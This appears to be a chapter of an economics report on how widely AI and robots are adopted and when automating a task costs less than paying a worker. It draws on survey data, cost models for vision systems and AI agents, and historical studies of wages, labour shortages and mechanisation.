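Surveys can count someone who opens a chatbot once a month as a user, so frequency matters. In August 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent every day, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the polling company Gallup. A year earlier, the figures were 45, 23 and 10 per cent, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use has grown proportionally much faster than occasional use, from a low base. Daily use ranges from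 44 per cent in technology companies to 8 per cent in the industry that uses AI least.

Frequent AI users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). In May, 65 per cent of employees whose organisations had brought in AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. The gains so far seem to come mostly from doing parts of the old job faster.

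### Why the figures disagree

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. One is the Census Bureau's and another is the workers' survey that Bick and colleagues use. The third is a poll of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. With the employment-weighted Census figure added, the results are:

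| What the figure counts | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% | Allen |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% | Allen |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment, according to executives | 78% | Allen |

Allen thinks the surveys' estimates of AI use differ mainly because they count different things. For example, an economy might have nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its staff work with it, then 10 per cent of firms use AI, 30 per cent of workers use it, and 91 per cent of workers work at a firm that does. Employment in the US is nearly as lopsided, since firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce.

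Weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment raises its figure only from 18 to 32 per cent, which is still 46 points below 78. The two figures are supposed to measure the same thing, so the wording of the questions and the choice of who answers them must matter a great deal.

A Census Bureau survey provides direct evidence that wording affects reported AI use. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. A factory that uses a chatbot to write advertisements would reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

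Survey respondents may also not know the answer. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that one employee in five could not tell Gallup whether their organisation had adopted AI. About a tenth of respondents to the Census Bureau's question chose "do not know". Others may be wrong without realising it. In the bureau's survey, firms that said their workers used AI for tasks accounted for 41 per cent of employment, but 41 per cent of all workers said they used generative AI themselves. Both figures could be accurate only if nearly everyone at those firms used it and almost no one elsewhere did. Even allowing for public employees, whom a business survey leaves out, managers must be missing a lot of what their staff do. Executives may instead overstate AI use, because they are under pressure to show that their companies are keeping up.

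Unlike the surveys, usage records count conversations. The number of conversations about a task depends on how common the task is, how many of the people doing it use AI, and how many conversations each piece of work takes. Suppose half of report writers and half of programmers use AI, and there are five times as many reports as programs. If a report takes two conversations and a program takes twenty, programming produces twice as many conversations as report writing, although adoption is the same.

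Sorting the conversations into tasks introduces more error. If an economics professor asks for help with data, the software classifies the chat as data analysis. But O*NET lists the professor's task as "research topics in area of expertise" and assigns data analysis to other occupations. Bick and colleagues found that classifiers had labelled more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT messages as editing written material, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4 per cent of workers. They compared records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with their own survey, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 (a perfect match would be 1). They conclude that measures of AI use by occupation based on chat records, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate.

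Data entry shows how much usage records and worker surveys can differ. It is one of the most heavily covered occupations in Anthropic's measure, at 67 per cent, but only 27 per cent of data entry keyers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI. Misclassified chats could account for some of this gap. Anthropic's records also include companies whose software sends documents straight to Claude, which may be another reason, since keyers aren't involved in that work and couldn't report it. If so, surveys of workers are weakest where automation is most complete, and the usage records are worth keeping despite their faults.

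### Counting robots

For physical work, the best count comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that collects sales figures from nearly all suppliers of industrial robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the world's factories had a record 5 million robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, but the stock grew by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones taken out of service.

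The growth is very uneven. China installed 59 per cent of the new robots in 2025, while installations in the European Union fell by 11 per cent (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*).

To compare places of different sizes, the federation divides the number of robots by the number of manufacturing employees. In 2024, Western Europe had 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, North America had 204 and Asia had 131 (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). Western Europe therefore had about one robot for every 37 factory employees, and Asia had about one for every 76. Most people do not work in factories, so the ratio for the whole workforce is far lower.

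About 2 per cent of firms in the United States owned a robot in the years up to 2018, according to the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. Suppliers' sales figures do not show this share. It has probably risen since, but even if it has doubled, about 96 per cent of firms still do not own one.

Outside factories, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 per cent more than in 2024, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports. Nearly half of them move goods around places such as warehouses and hospitals.

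Robot counts leave out most of the machinery that has replaced human labour. To count as an industrial robot, a machine must be reprogrammable, suit more than one purpose and move along at least three axes. Bottling lines, combine harvesters and cash machines do not meet that definition. An industry can therefore have few robots and still be heavily automated, especially in farming and in factories that have made the same product for decades.

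## When automating a task costs less than paying a worker

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person who does it now. If the firm would get the same output either way, automation pays when, over a year:

user cost of capital + running costs + supervision + errors < wages saved

The user cost of capital is the yearly cost of owning the machine, made up of interest on the money tied up in it, wear and obsolescence, and taxes. Running costs cover electricity, repairs, licences and rented computing. Supervision is the time people spend instructing the machine and checking its work, valued at their pay. Errors cost money to correct, and unnoticed ones can cost far more.

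Firms can easily overestimate the wages that automation saves. If a program saves each of six clerks ten minutes a day, it saves an hour of pay on paper, but the firm still employs six clerks. The firm gains only if the clerks use the time for something it values, or if it can eventually pay for fewer hours.

Leaving taxes aside, the user cost is the equal yearly payment that would repay the machine's price, with interest, over its working life. For a machine that costs $100,000 and has no resale value, the payment is:

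| Working life | At 5% interest | At 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $53,800 | $57,600 |
| 5 years | $23,100 | $26,400 |
| 10 years | $13,000 | $16,300 |
| 20 years | $8,000 | $11,700 |

A machine that is obsolete after two years costs more than twice as much per year as an equally priced one that lasts five. Interest rates matter more for long-lived equipment. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent adds 14 per cent to the yearly cost of a machine that lasts five years, but 46 per cent if it lasts twenty. High interest rates therefore discourage investment in automated warehouses more than in software.

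A machine's user cost hardly depends on how much work it does, so the cost per item falls as volume rises. The five-year machine adds $2.31 to the cost of each item if it handles 10,000 a year, and 23 cents if it handles 100,000. A worker's pay per item is about the same at both volumes. A large firm can therefore profit from a machine that would lose money for a small one, just as a firm in a high-wage country can profit from one that would lose money where wages are low.

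### Robots and their installation

A robot arm needs a gripper, a safety fence, sensors, a program and a supply of correctly positioned parts before it can do any work. A common rule of thumb is that the arm makes up about a third of the cost of a working installation. Suppose the arm costs $60,000 and everything else costs $120,000. Spread over ten years at 5 per cent interest, the $180,000 total comes to about $23,300 a year. Power, repairs and a technician's time add another $15,000 a year, so the robot costs $38,300 a year, which is less than a worker who costs $50,000.

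The firm can often move the arm to another job, but most of the installation suits only one product. If the firm redesigns the product after three years, it has to recover the $120,000 in three years instead of ten, which raises the total cost to about $66,800 a year. That is too much to pay to replace one worker, but it could still be worth paying to replace two who work successive shifts.

Halving the price of a robot arm would cut the upfront cost by only a sixth. A robot that a firm could set up for a new product in an afternoon would help much more, especially small manufacturers that change products often.

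### A vision system for a bakery

Custom software has installation costs too. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a small bakery. Its five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking that ingredients are fit to use. A camera and a trained model might be able to do this. The bakery pays 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or about $14,000 a year, in wages for the checking.

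In their model, the engineering for a vision system costs $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Both figures come from a single earlier project. Over five years at 5 per cent interest, that is about $650,000 a year before any spending on data or computing. The bakery would save about $14,000 a year, or roughly two cents for every dollar it spent. A chain paying the same wages would need about 225 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering costs alone. The small bakery's saving would also be hard to realize, because the checking adds up to less than a third of one baker's job.

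Svanberg and colleagues then applied the test to US businesses outside farming. They went through O*NET by hand and found 414 tasks that a vision system might do. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of a system with that accuracy, and compared it with what firms of different sizes pay for the task. Because the system had to match the worker, they treated the benefits as equal and compared only the costs.

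At the prices of the time, the vision tasks worth automating accounted for 23 per cent of the pay for all vision tasks. Vision tasks made up only 1.6 per cent of all pay, so those worth automating made up about 0.4 per cent of it. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

Changing the assumptions made less difference than the table of user costs might suggest. Svanberg and colleagues tried machine lifetimes from two to ten years and engineering costs from a fifth of their estimate to double it. No single change to the costs raised the share above 33 per cent. Combining free data, free computing and a much smaller engineering team raised it to only 49 per cent. Vision work is spread thinly across many small firms and minor duties, and for some of it even a $1,000 system would cost more than it saved.

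Sharing made much more difference. If 1,000 bakeries used the same system, the engineering would cost each of them $650 a year. With one system per task for the whole economy, tasks accounting for 88 per cent of vision pay became worth automating. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the research, adds the condition that suppliers keep their prices competitive. A supplier without rivals could charge each bakery nearly as much as the system saved the bakery. Svanberg's team doubted that one supplier could sign up most of an industry, because firms resist change and may not want to share their data.

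The 23 per cent figure is now mostly of historical interest because it describes custom systems at 2022 and 2023 prices. In the study's fastest scenario, costs halve every year, and by 2026 it is worth automating vision tasks that account for half of the pay for such work.

### Why partial automation can be cheapest

Svanberg's team let firms choose only between a system as accurate as a worker and no system. A successor study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), lets firms choose how accurate the system is and leave the rest of the work to people.

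Each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Li and colleagues measured this by training a vision model in 80 settings, varying the number of images, the size of the model and the number of categories, and fitting an equation to the results. The equation implies that a small system replaces 80 per cent of the human time on a task with two possible answers. Using four times as many images and about a hundred times as much training computation raises this to only 91 per cent. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase raises the share from 35 to 75 per cent.

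A firm should therefore keep paying for accuracy only until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. With invented figures for a task on which each firm spends $1 million a year:

| Share of the work automated | Extra yearly cost | Extra saving, one firm | Extra saving, ten firms sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 80% | $300,000 | $800,000 | $8,000,000 |
| From 80 to 95% | $120,000 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
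| From 95 to 100% | $400,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

A firm on its own automates 95 per cent of the work and keeps people for the rest. Ten firms that share the system automate all of it, because their combined savings from automating the last 5 per cent exceed the cost.

The study also needs a way to convert accuracy into labour saved, and for this it uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a warehouse worker sorts photographs of returned parts into 16 equally common types. Starting from nothing, this takes four yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the possibilities. Workers make some mistakes, so suppose that they leave half a question's worth of uncertainty. They have then resolved 3.5 questions. If an AI system leaves 1.2 questions' worth, it has resolved 2.8. The share of labour saved is:

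(4 − 1.2) ÷ (4 − 0.5) = 80 per cent

In general, the share is the uncertainty the system removes divided by the uncertainty a worker would remove. If the system removes at least as much as a worker would, the share is 100 per cent.

I would expect this conversion to be too generous in many workplaces, but its basis is at least clear.

 

The conversion assumes that the time a worker needs is proportional to the remaining uncertainty. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments on reaction times and reading. A system that narrows 16 types to two saves a lot of time if the worker trusts the shortlist, but much less if the worker has to examine each photograph again in case the right type is missing.

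Li and colleagues find that automation would replace 10.8 per cent of the pay for vision tasks if each firm built its own system, 8.4 points through partial automation and 2.4 through full automation. This is lower than the earlier 23 per cent because the newer study assumes higher costs, including $2.14 million to build a system, $295,000 a year to maintain it, and retraining six times a year instead of once.

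If the firms in each narrowly defined industry share systems, the figure rises to 96.7 per cent. With one system per task for the whole economy, it is 99.6 per cent, of which 95.8 points are full automation. By the study's own numbers, then, its headline conclusion that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run holds mainly when firms build systems separately. However, "full" automation here covers only the visual part of a task, and even with complete sharing, the pay replaced stays below 4 per cent of all US pay.

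### Do the vision results apply to general-purpose models?

Li's team expects the same logic to hold for language models, because they also need ever more data and computing for each gain in accuracy. But when a firm subscribes to a general-purpose model, the developer spreads the cost of building it over millions of users. Much office work is therefore already close to the case in which users share the cost. Subscribers also get more accuracy whenever a better model comes out. The best AI agent completed 43 per cent of 690 simulated office tasks in 2024 and 97.7 per cent in 2026, according to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026).

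Each firm still has to connect the model to its own records, adapt it to the firm's rules and test the result. Svanberg's team thought this would often be easier for language than for vision, because language models transfer better between settings and firms already hold a lot of text. Neither study measured how many language tasks need this customisation, and the newer one took its accuracy requirements from a 2023 survey. The 11 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for office work, but the advantage of scale and the high cost of the last few per cent of accuracy probably apply there too.

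### What a completed task costs

With a rented model, the user cost of capital is small, and most of the cost lies in running the agent, checking its work and dealing with failures. Suppose an attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *k*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, a person does the task at cost *h*. The expected cost is *c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*h*, so the agent saves money when:

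*c* + *k* < *p* × *h*

Take a report that a worker paid $60 an hour writes in two hours, for $120. An agent charges $5 per attempt, and the checker catches every failure:

| Agent succeeds | Time to check | Agent | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 minutes | $5 | $20 | $48 | $73 |
| 60% | 1 hour | $5 | $60 | $48 | $113 |
| 40% | 1 hour | $5 | $60 | $72 | $137 |
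| 95% | 20 minutes | $5 | $20 | $6 | $31 |

The agent's fee is the same in every row, but the total in the last row is less than a quarter of the total in the third. At 95 per cent, the firm might also consider not checking, which would be cheaper if an unnoticed error costs less than $520 on average. An error in an internal summary may well cost less than that, but one in a contract could cost far more.

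Published costs for automating a task usually include the fee for the AI agent and sometimes the cost of failed attempts, but rarely the cost of checking the work. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents wrote training exercises for other AI models at a cost of $4.81 to $27.69 per usable exercise. These figures include rejected attempts but not the computing used to test and judge the exercises.

*Vero* (2026) tested AI agents on writing whole programs with mathematical proofs that the programs worked. The most capable agent, GPT-5.5, cost $106 per completed program, compared with $182 to $464 for the others, although these figures rely partly on estimated costs. Weaker agents cost less per requirement met because they met the easy ones, but a customer usually needs the whole program. For three of the four agents, a typical unfinished attempt cost more than a finished one because costs kept adding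 up until the agent's time ran out.

These amounts are low compared with a software engineer's pay of about $120 an hour. But software can check a proof automatically, and it can't do that for most office work. Failures also add more to the cost of harder tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per attempt and a success rate of 15.8 per cent, so each accepted project could cost up to $950, compared with an average of $633 for a professional.

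A careless check can make a failed task look like a cheap success. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated circuit whose electrical distortion was a few per cent on one common measure but about 41 per cent in the full recording.

### The limits of supervision

Sharing a system among many firms spreads the cost of building it, but each firm still has to check its own output. Li's calculation doesn't include a separate cost for this checking, so full automation may be the cheapest option less often than the economy-wide figure implies.

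*The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) presents a model based on the worker's limited time. In the model, an AI tool can help only if an hour of supervising it yields more than the worker could produce in an hour of doing the same tasks. Even then, using the tool all day may not be worthwhile, because the job also needs things the tool does badly. Workers may therefore use it for only part of the day, for reasons unrelated to the price of the software.

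Supervision can also limit how many agents a firm should run. In the simulation in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a software team can have more agents than its developers can supervise, and some of the extra agents add cost without improving the outcome. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises the longer-term problem that, where checking requires an expert, the expert's pay may rise faster than checking speeds up, so each check takes less time but costs more. Firms would then be tempted to skip checks. According to the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), skipping them can lower the overall success rate when the AI is less reliable than the worker.

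### Falling prices and scarce computing power

In data from the payments company Ramp, the top 1 per cent of firms spend $7,500 per employee a month on AI, while the median firm spends $11.38 (Dina, 2026, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said that computing cost far more than the employees on his team (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). His team does AI research at a chip company, so it is not typical.

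*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber has capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee a month. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour, spending the full $1,500 is worthwhile if it saves more than 12.5 hours of work a month. A large AI bill does not show that agents cost more per task than people, because the firm may be getting much more work done. The firm may also be paying for work that nobody needed, which some companies encouraged by ranking employees by how much AI they used.

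In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the newest agents were becoming less competitive with people on cost. He used a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and divided each agent's costs by the time a person would need for the same work. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what an agent could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

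Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that he compared only models that were the best available at their release, and so missed how quickly a given level of ability gets cheaper. For example, *WorkBench Revisited* reports that Qwen3.5, a newer model, does better on the office tasks than GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost.

A firm that always uses the newest model for the longest tasks may pay more each year, even as the cost of any particular task falls. The falling cost per task matters more for whether automation is cheaper than a worker, because a firm needs only the cheapest model that is good enough. So far, falling prices have clearly been the stronger trend for tasks that models could already do.

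Prices could still rise for a time. Landymore reports the view that AI companies are selling below cost to win customers. Users will also bid up the price of computing if demand for agents outgrows the supply of chips. The effect on the total cost of a task would depend on the agent's share of it. In the first row of the report example, raising the agent's fee from $5 to $50 would raise the total from $73 to $118, almost as much as the worker costs. Cutting the fee from $5 to 50 cents would save only $4.50, because checking and redoing the work would still cost $68.

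## How wages, labour supply and taxes change the incentive to automate

The factory robot in the earlier example costs $38,300 a year to own and run. If it replaces one worker, it saves money wherever that worker costs more than this. Where pay is lower, it has to replace more people:

| Yearly cost of a worker | Gain or loss from replacing one | Workers it must replace to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
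| $50,000 | +$11,700 | 1 |
| $20,000 | −$18,300 | 2 |
| $8,000 | −$30,300 | 5 |

The table uses the same robot cost everywhere. In poor countries a robot often costs more, because firms pay higher interest and wait longer for spare parts. At 10 per cent interest instead of 5, the same robot costs about $44,300 a year.

The incentive to automate depends on the cost of labour per unit of output, rather than on daily pay alone. A worker who earns twice as much as another and produces twice as much costs the employer the same per unit.

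Rich countries use more machines, but this doesn't prove that high wages cause automation, because machines also raise output per worker, which lets firms pay higher wages. Economists have therefore looked for events that changed the supply or price of labour for reasons unrelated to automation.

### High wages and cheap coal in Britain

The economic historian Robert Allen thinks the cost of labour explains why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. In his account, eighteenth-century British workers were expensive compared with machinery, and coal near the mines was exceptionally cheap. Inventors in Britain therefore had much more reason than inventors in France and India to develop machines that saved labour and burned coal.

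Allen's clearest example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine from the 1760s that let one person spin many threads at once. In a 2009 paper, he compared its price with the wages it saved. Buying one returned about 38 per cent a year in England and 2.5 per cent in France, while a buyer in India would have lost money. By around 1790, Britain had about 20,000 jennies and France had about 900.

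The price of coal made little difference to whether the spinning jenny was worth using, but it mattered a lot for the steam engines that later drove cotton mills. The earliest engines burned so much coal that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. As engineers made engines and spinning machines more efficient, the machines also became profitable in countries with lower wages and more expensive coal.

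Other historians dispute the wage figures. Many of the London wages come from the accounts of building projects. Judy Stephenson argued in 2018 that these accounts often record what a contractor charged the client, and the workers received 20 to 30 per cent less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of hand spinners' earnings and concluded in 2019 that most spinners earned too little for high wages to explain the jenny. Allen rejected their reading of the evidence in 2020. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda accept that British pay was high, but argue that British workers were better fed and more skilled, so they may not have been expensive for what they produced.

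Allen's calculation for France has also been disputed. Ugo Gragnolati, Daniele Moschella and Emanuele Pugliese reworked it in 2011 on the assumption that spinners would use the time they saved to spin more yarn, and found that the jenny would have been profitable there as well.

The objections weaken the comparison with France more than the one with India, where labour was far cheaper. They also matter more for why the British invented these machines than for whether cheap labour delays the use of existing machines. More recent events provide better evidence on the second question.

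### Two sudden losses of farm labour

From 1942, the bracero programme allowed Mexican men to do seasonal work on US farms. The US government ended it in December 1964, excluding almost half a million people, hoping to raise the pay of domestic farmworkers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none.

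If growers had kept farming in the same way, theory predicts that wages would have risen most where the most braceros left. The data rule out a rise of the predicted size and are consistent with no effect on wages or employment. Clemens and colleagues attribute this largely to growers adopting methods that needed less labour and changing what they planted. In California, machines harvested about 4 per cent of processing tomatoes in 1964 and about 95 per cent in 1968. Growers had no such machine for asparagus, and its production fell.

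The tomato harvester was already on sale when the programme ended, so the case is good evidence that losing cheap labour speeds up the adoption of an existing machine. It provides little evidence about whether a labour shortage leads people to invent one. A comparison between states would also miss any wage change that was the same nationwide.

The Mississippi flood of 1927, which covered 26,000 square miles, removed workers from some counties but not from neighbouring ones. White planters in the region relied on low-paid black workers to grow cotton. They kept these workers partly by offering protection from racial violence, and partly through threats and laws that made it hard to leave. After the flood, the Red Cross housed 45 per cent of the black population of the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas in camps that the planters effectively controlled. Guards beat people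 they caught trying to leave, but many families still went north.

Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used census data from 1900 to 1970 to compare counties flooded in 1927 with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood. Southern planters had hardly used tractors before then, although tractors were available that needed about 30 per cent less labour than mules and horses to plant and cultivate cotton. The black population of the flooded counties fell immediately and did not recover. Farms there then became larger and more mechanised than in the other counties.

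Counties along other large southern rivers showed little change of this kind, so being close to a river doesn't explain the difference. The flood may also have affected farming directly, for example by ruining old equipment, but Hornbeck and Naidu think this fits their results less well than the loss of labour does. The later decades are harder to interpret because, once mechanical cotton pickers arrived, machines drove workers away as well as replacing those who had already left.

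Land values in the flooded counties did not rise as planters mechanised. If tractors had been more profitable for the planters than cheap labour, land should have become more valuable. The planters seem to have mechanised because they had lost the cheap labour they preferred, which would also explain why they tried so hard to keep their workers.

### Immigration and factory machinery

Immigration can reduce the incentive to automate by increasing the supply of less-skilled labour. In the 1980s and 1990s, less-skilled immigrants to the United States tended to settle where people from their home countries already lived, so this supply grew much faster in some cities than in others for reasons that had little to do with local factories. Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, found that metal and equipment plants in cities where the supply grew faster adopted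 significantly less automation machinery per unit of output than plants elsewhere, although both groups initially had similar plans for adopting it.

The plans make it less likely that immigrants just moved to cities whose manufacturers had no interest in automation. An earlier working paper of his, *Immigration, skill mix, and the choice of technique* (2005), used surveys of factories from 1988 and 1993. Where less-skilled labour was more plentiful, plants used less automation than comparable plants in the same narrow industry elsewhere, and some stopped using technology they already had.

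These results apply to machinery that replaced the least-skilled workers and made workers with middling skills more useful. Factory machinery has not always had these effects. Jeanne Lafortune, Ethan Lewis and José Tessada studied immigration to US counties between 1860 and 1930, using literacy as their measure of skill. Early in that period, machinery and other capital complemented both skilled and less-skilled labour, but complemented less-skilled labour more strongly. The pattern began to reverse around 1890. A large supply of cheap labour therefore discourages investment in machines that replace it, but may encourage investment in machines that need many unskilled people to run them.

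### Ageing populations and minimum wages

Robots mostly do manual production work, which firms usually give to younger and middle-aged adults. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo therefore expected firms to buy more robots in countries where these workers were becoming scarce. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), they measured ageing as the change in the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55. Differences in ageing accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

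In the United States, areas that aged faster also had more companies that install robots. The link was stronger in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers and had more tasks suitable for robots, as we would expect if a shortage of these workers encourages automation.

Robots might affect where people of working age choose to live, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also used birth rates from decades earlier, which robots could not have influenced. This doesn't rule out every other explanation. Germany, Japan and South Korea are ageing quickly, but they also have large car and electronics industries, and these two industries buy most of the world's robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for differences in industry, but such adjustments are imprecise with only a few dozen countries. The study also offers little evidence about office work, where experience often makes older employees more productive.

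A minimum wage raises the price of labour without making workers scarcer. Grace Lordan and David Neumark used US survey data from 1980 to 2015 to study its effect on people with no more than a high-school education. They classed jobs made up largely of routine tasks as automatable. They reported in 2018 that a one-dollar rise in the minimum wage reduced the share of this group's employment in automatable jobs by about 0.4 percentage points. Workers who had held such jobs also became more likely to be out of work.

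This is a small change, and Lordan and Neumark did not observe any machines, so employers could instead have closed a site, moved production or given the work to better-educated staff. Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan found in 2019 that minimum-wage rises reduced low-paid routine jobs that were mainly mental, such as cashiers' jobs, but not routine manual ones. Other low-paid jobs grew, so the overall short-run effect on employment was small. The two studies suggest that higher minimum wages lead employers to automate some routine work, but they give little support to predictions of mass automation after a pay rise.

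Unions can also raise pay and so strengthen the case for a machine, though some of them negotiate contracts that limit its use.

### When displaced workers accept lower pay

Automation can lower wages enough to make further automation unprofitable. Suppose one factory buys robots and lays off several hundred people, who then apply to the factory next door. With so many applicants, the second factory can hire at a total cost of $37,000 a year instead of $50,000. The robot still costs $38,300, so the second factory keeps its workers.

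In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model of the whole economy, labour becomes cheaper relative to capital when machines take over tasks. This weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to find new uses for labour.

Low wages reduced the incentive to replace Britain's hand-loom weavers. The power loom was in commercial use by the early nineteenth century, but around 1830 some 200,000 people were still weaving cotton by hand, for less than half of what they had earned in 1805. Early power looms also worked badly with fine cloth, which further slowed their spread.

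When more low-skilled people look for work, firms can also limit how far pay falls by using less machinery and employing more of them. In his review *Immigration and Production Technology*, Lewis (2012) reports simulations in which a realistic link between machinery and skill reduces immigration's effect on relative wages by 40 per cent. The same should apply when the extra job seekers have lost factory jobs to automation, provided they can do the work on offer.

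However, minimum wages, unemployment benefits and the cost of getting to work all limit how far pay can fall, and an accounts clerk who loses her job does not lower the pay of electricians. Machines may also be getting cheaper. If the robot's yearly cost falls by 10 per cent a year, it will be about $22,600 after five years, and a worker would have to cost less than that to compete. Lower pay is therefore likely to delay automation where machines are improving slowly, but it offers much less protection against software whose price for a given level of ability drops steeply every year.

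### Automation in low-wage countries

Most scores of exposure to automation give a task the same rating in every country, but *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to rate 18,797 tasks under the conditions of each of 124 countries. It counts a task as exposed only if typical employers in that country could use current technology to reduce the human labour in a substantial part of the task, reliably and cheaply enough to be worthwhile.

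By this definition, the share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of ratings were for tasks that the model classified as exposed in the United States but not locally, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income countries.

Cheap labour could account for part of this gap, but the Atlas does not isolate its effect. Machinery, digital records and connected computer systems often appeared in the model's explanations of why a task was exposed in one country and not in another. For example, a program can check who owns a piece of land if there is a formal registry, but not if the answer depends on what people in the local office know. China's position at the top of the list also shows that a country can have the most work suitable for automation without having the highest wages.

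The type of technology also varies with a country's income. Software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program, accounts for more than half of exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. The share for robots and other physical machinery rises from about 5 per cent to 25 per cent. One would expect this if costs matter, since copying a program costs little, while every robot needs its own hardware, installation and repairs.

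Like other exposure scores, these ratings are opinions, and a second model's ratings matched them on whether a task was exposed in only about three-quarters of cases. The task list was written for the United States and fits informal work badly. However, in 11 of 12 countries, the local ratings were better than ratings that were the same for every country at predicting how advanced firms' technology was, so they contain information about national differences.

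AI use also differs with national income. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) reports that Claude use per working-age person was about four times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income countries in late 2025. In middle-income countries, computing professionals accounted for 48 per cent of use and teachers for 24 per cent. Low wages may contribute to the gap, but so may poor internet access and the price of a subscription, and data on the use of one company's product can't separate these causes.

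Online freelancing shows how wages affect the incentive to automate, because a client in New York can choose between an AI agent and a person in Nairobi. In the earlier example of a $120 report, a $5 agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time saves money if checking takes less than 67 minutes at $60 an hour. If a freelancer would write the same report for $12, the agent saves money only if checking takes less than about two minutes.

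For *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 Kenyan freelancers in 2024 and interviewed 20. The freelancers were moderately worried about losing work to AI, and this was true even of developers, whose jobs his model rated as the most vulnerable. One software developer said that clients had turned to AI for writing but came back for human editing when they were disappointed with the quality. A customer-service agent kept her job when the American company she worked for automated its replies to customers, because it moved her to making the changes customers requested. She also complained that the company's remote workers did not get the medical and pension benefits that its American staff received.

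Latif concludes that freelancers' low pay and AI tools' errors are delaying automation. This is his interpretation, since he did not compare clients' costs or observe their decisions. His sample is small, he recruited it partly through personal contacts, and the interviews took place before AI agents gained most of their current abilities. Freelancers could also easily lose this protection from automation. In the cost example, if an agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time and charged 50 cents, the client could spend nearly 11 minutes checking its work and still save money compared with hiring the $12 freelancer.

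Low-paid freelancers abroad can also slow automation in rich countries. A firm that can send its transcription to Kenya has less reason to automate it than a firm in the same high-wage city that can hire only locally.

### Taxes on labour and machines

Taxes can make a worker more expensive than a machine that would otherwise cost more. Suppose someone would do a job for $30,000 a year after tax. If taxes take a quarter of what the employer spends on labour, the job costs the employer $40,000. A lightly taxed robot at $38,300 is then cheaper for the firm, even though providing it uses more of society's resources than the worker would need in pay. If the worker would accept $27,000, the job costs $36,000 and the firm keeps the person. Low wages therefore discourage automation while taxes on labour encourage it, and the firm's decision depends on which effect is larger.

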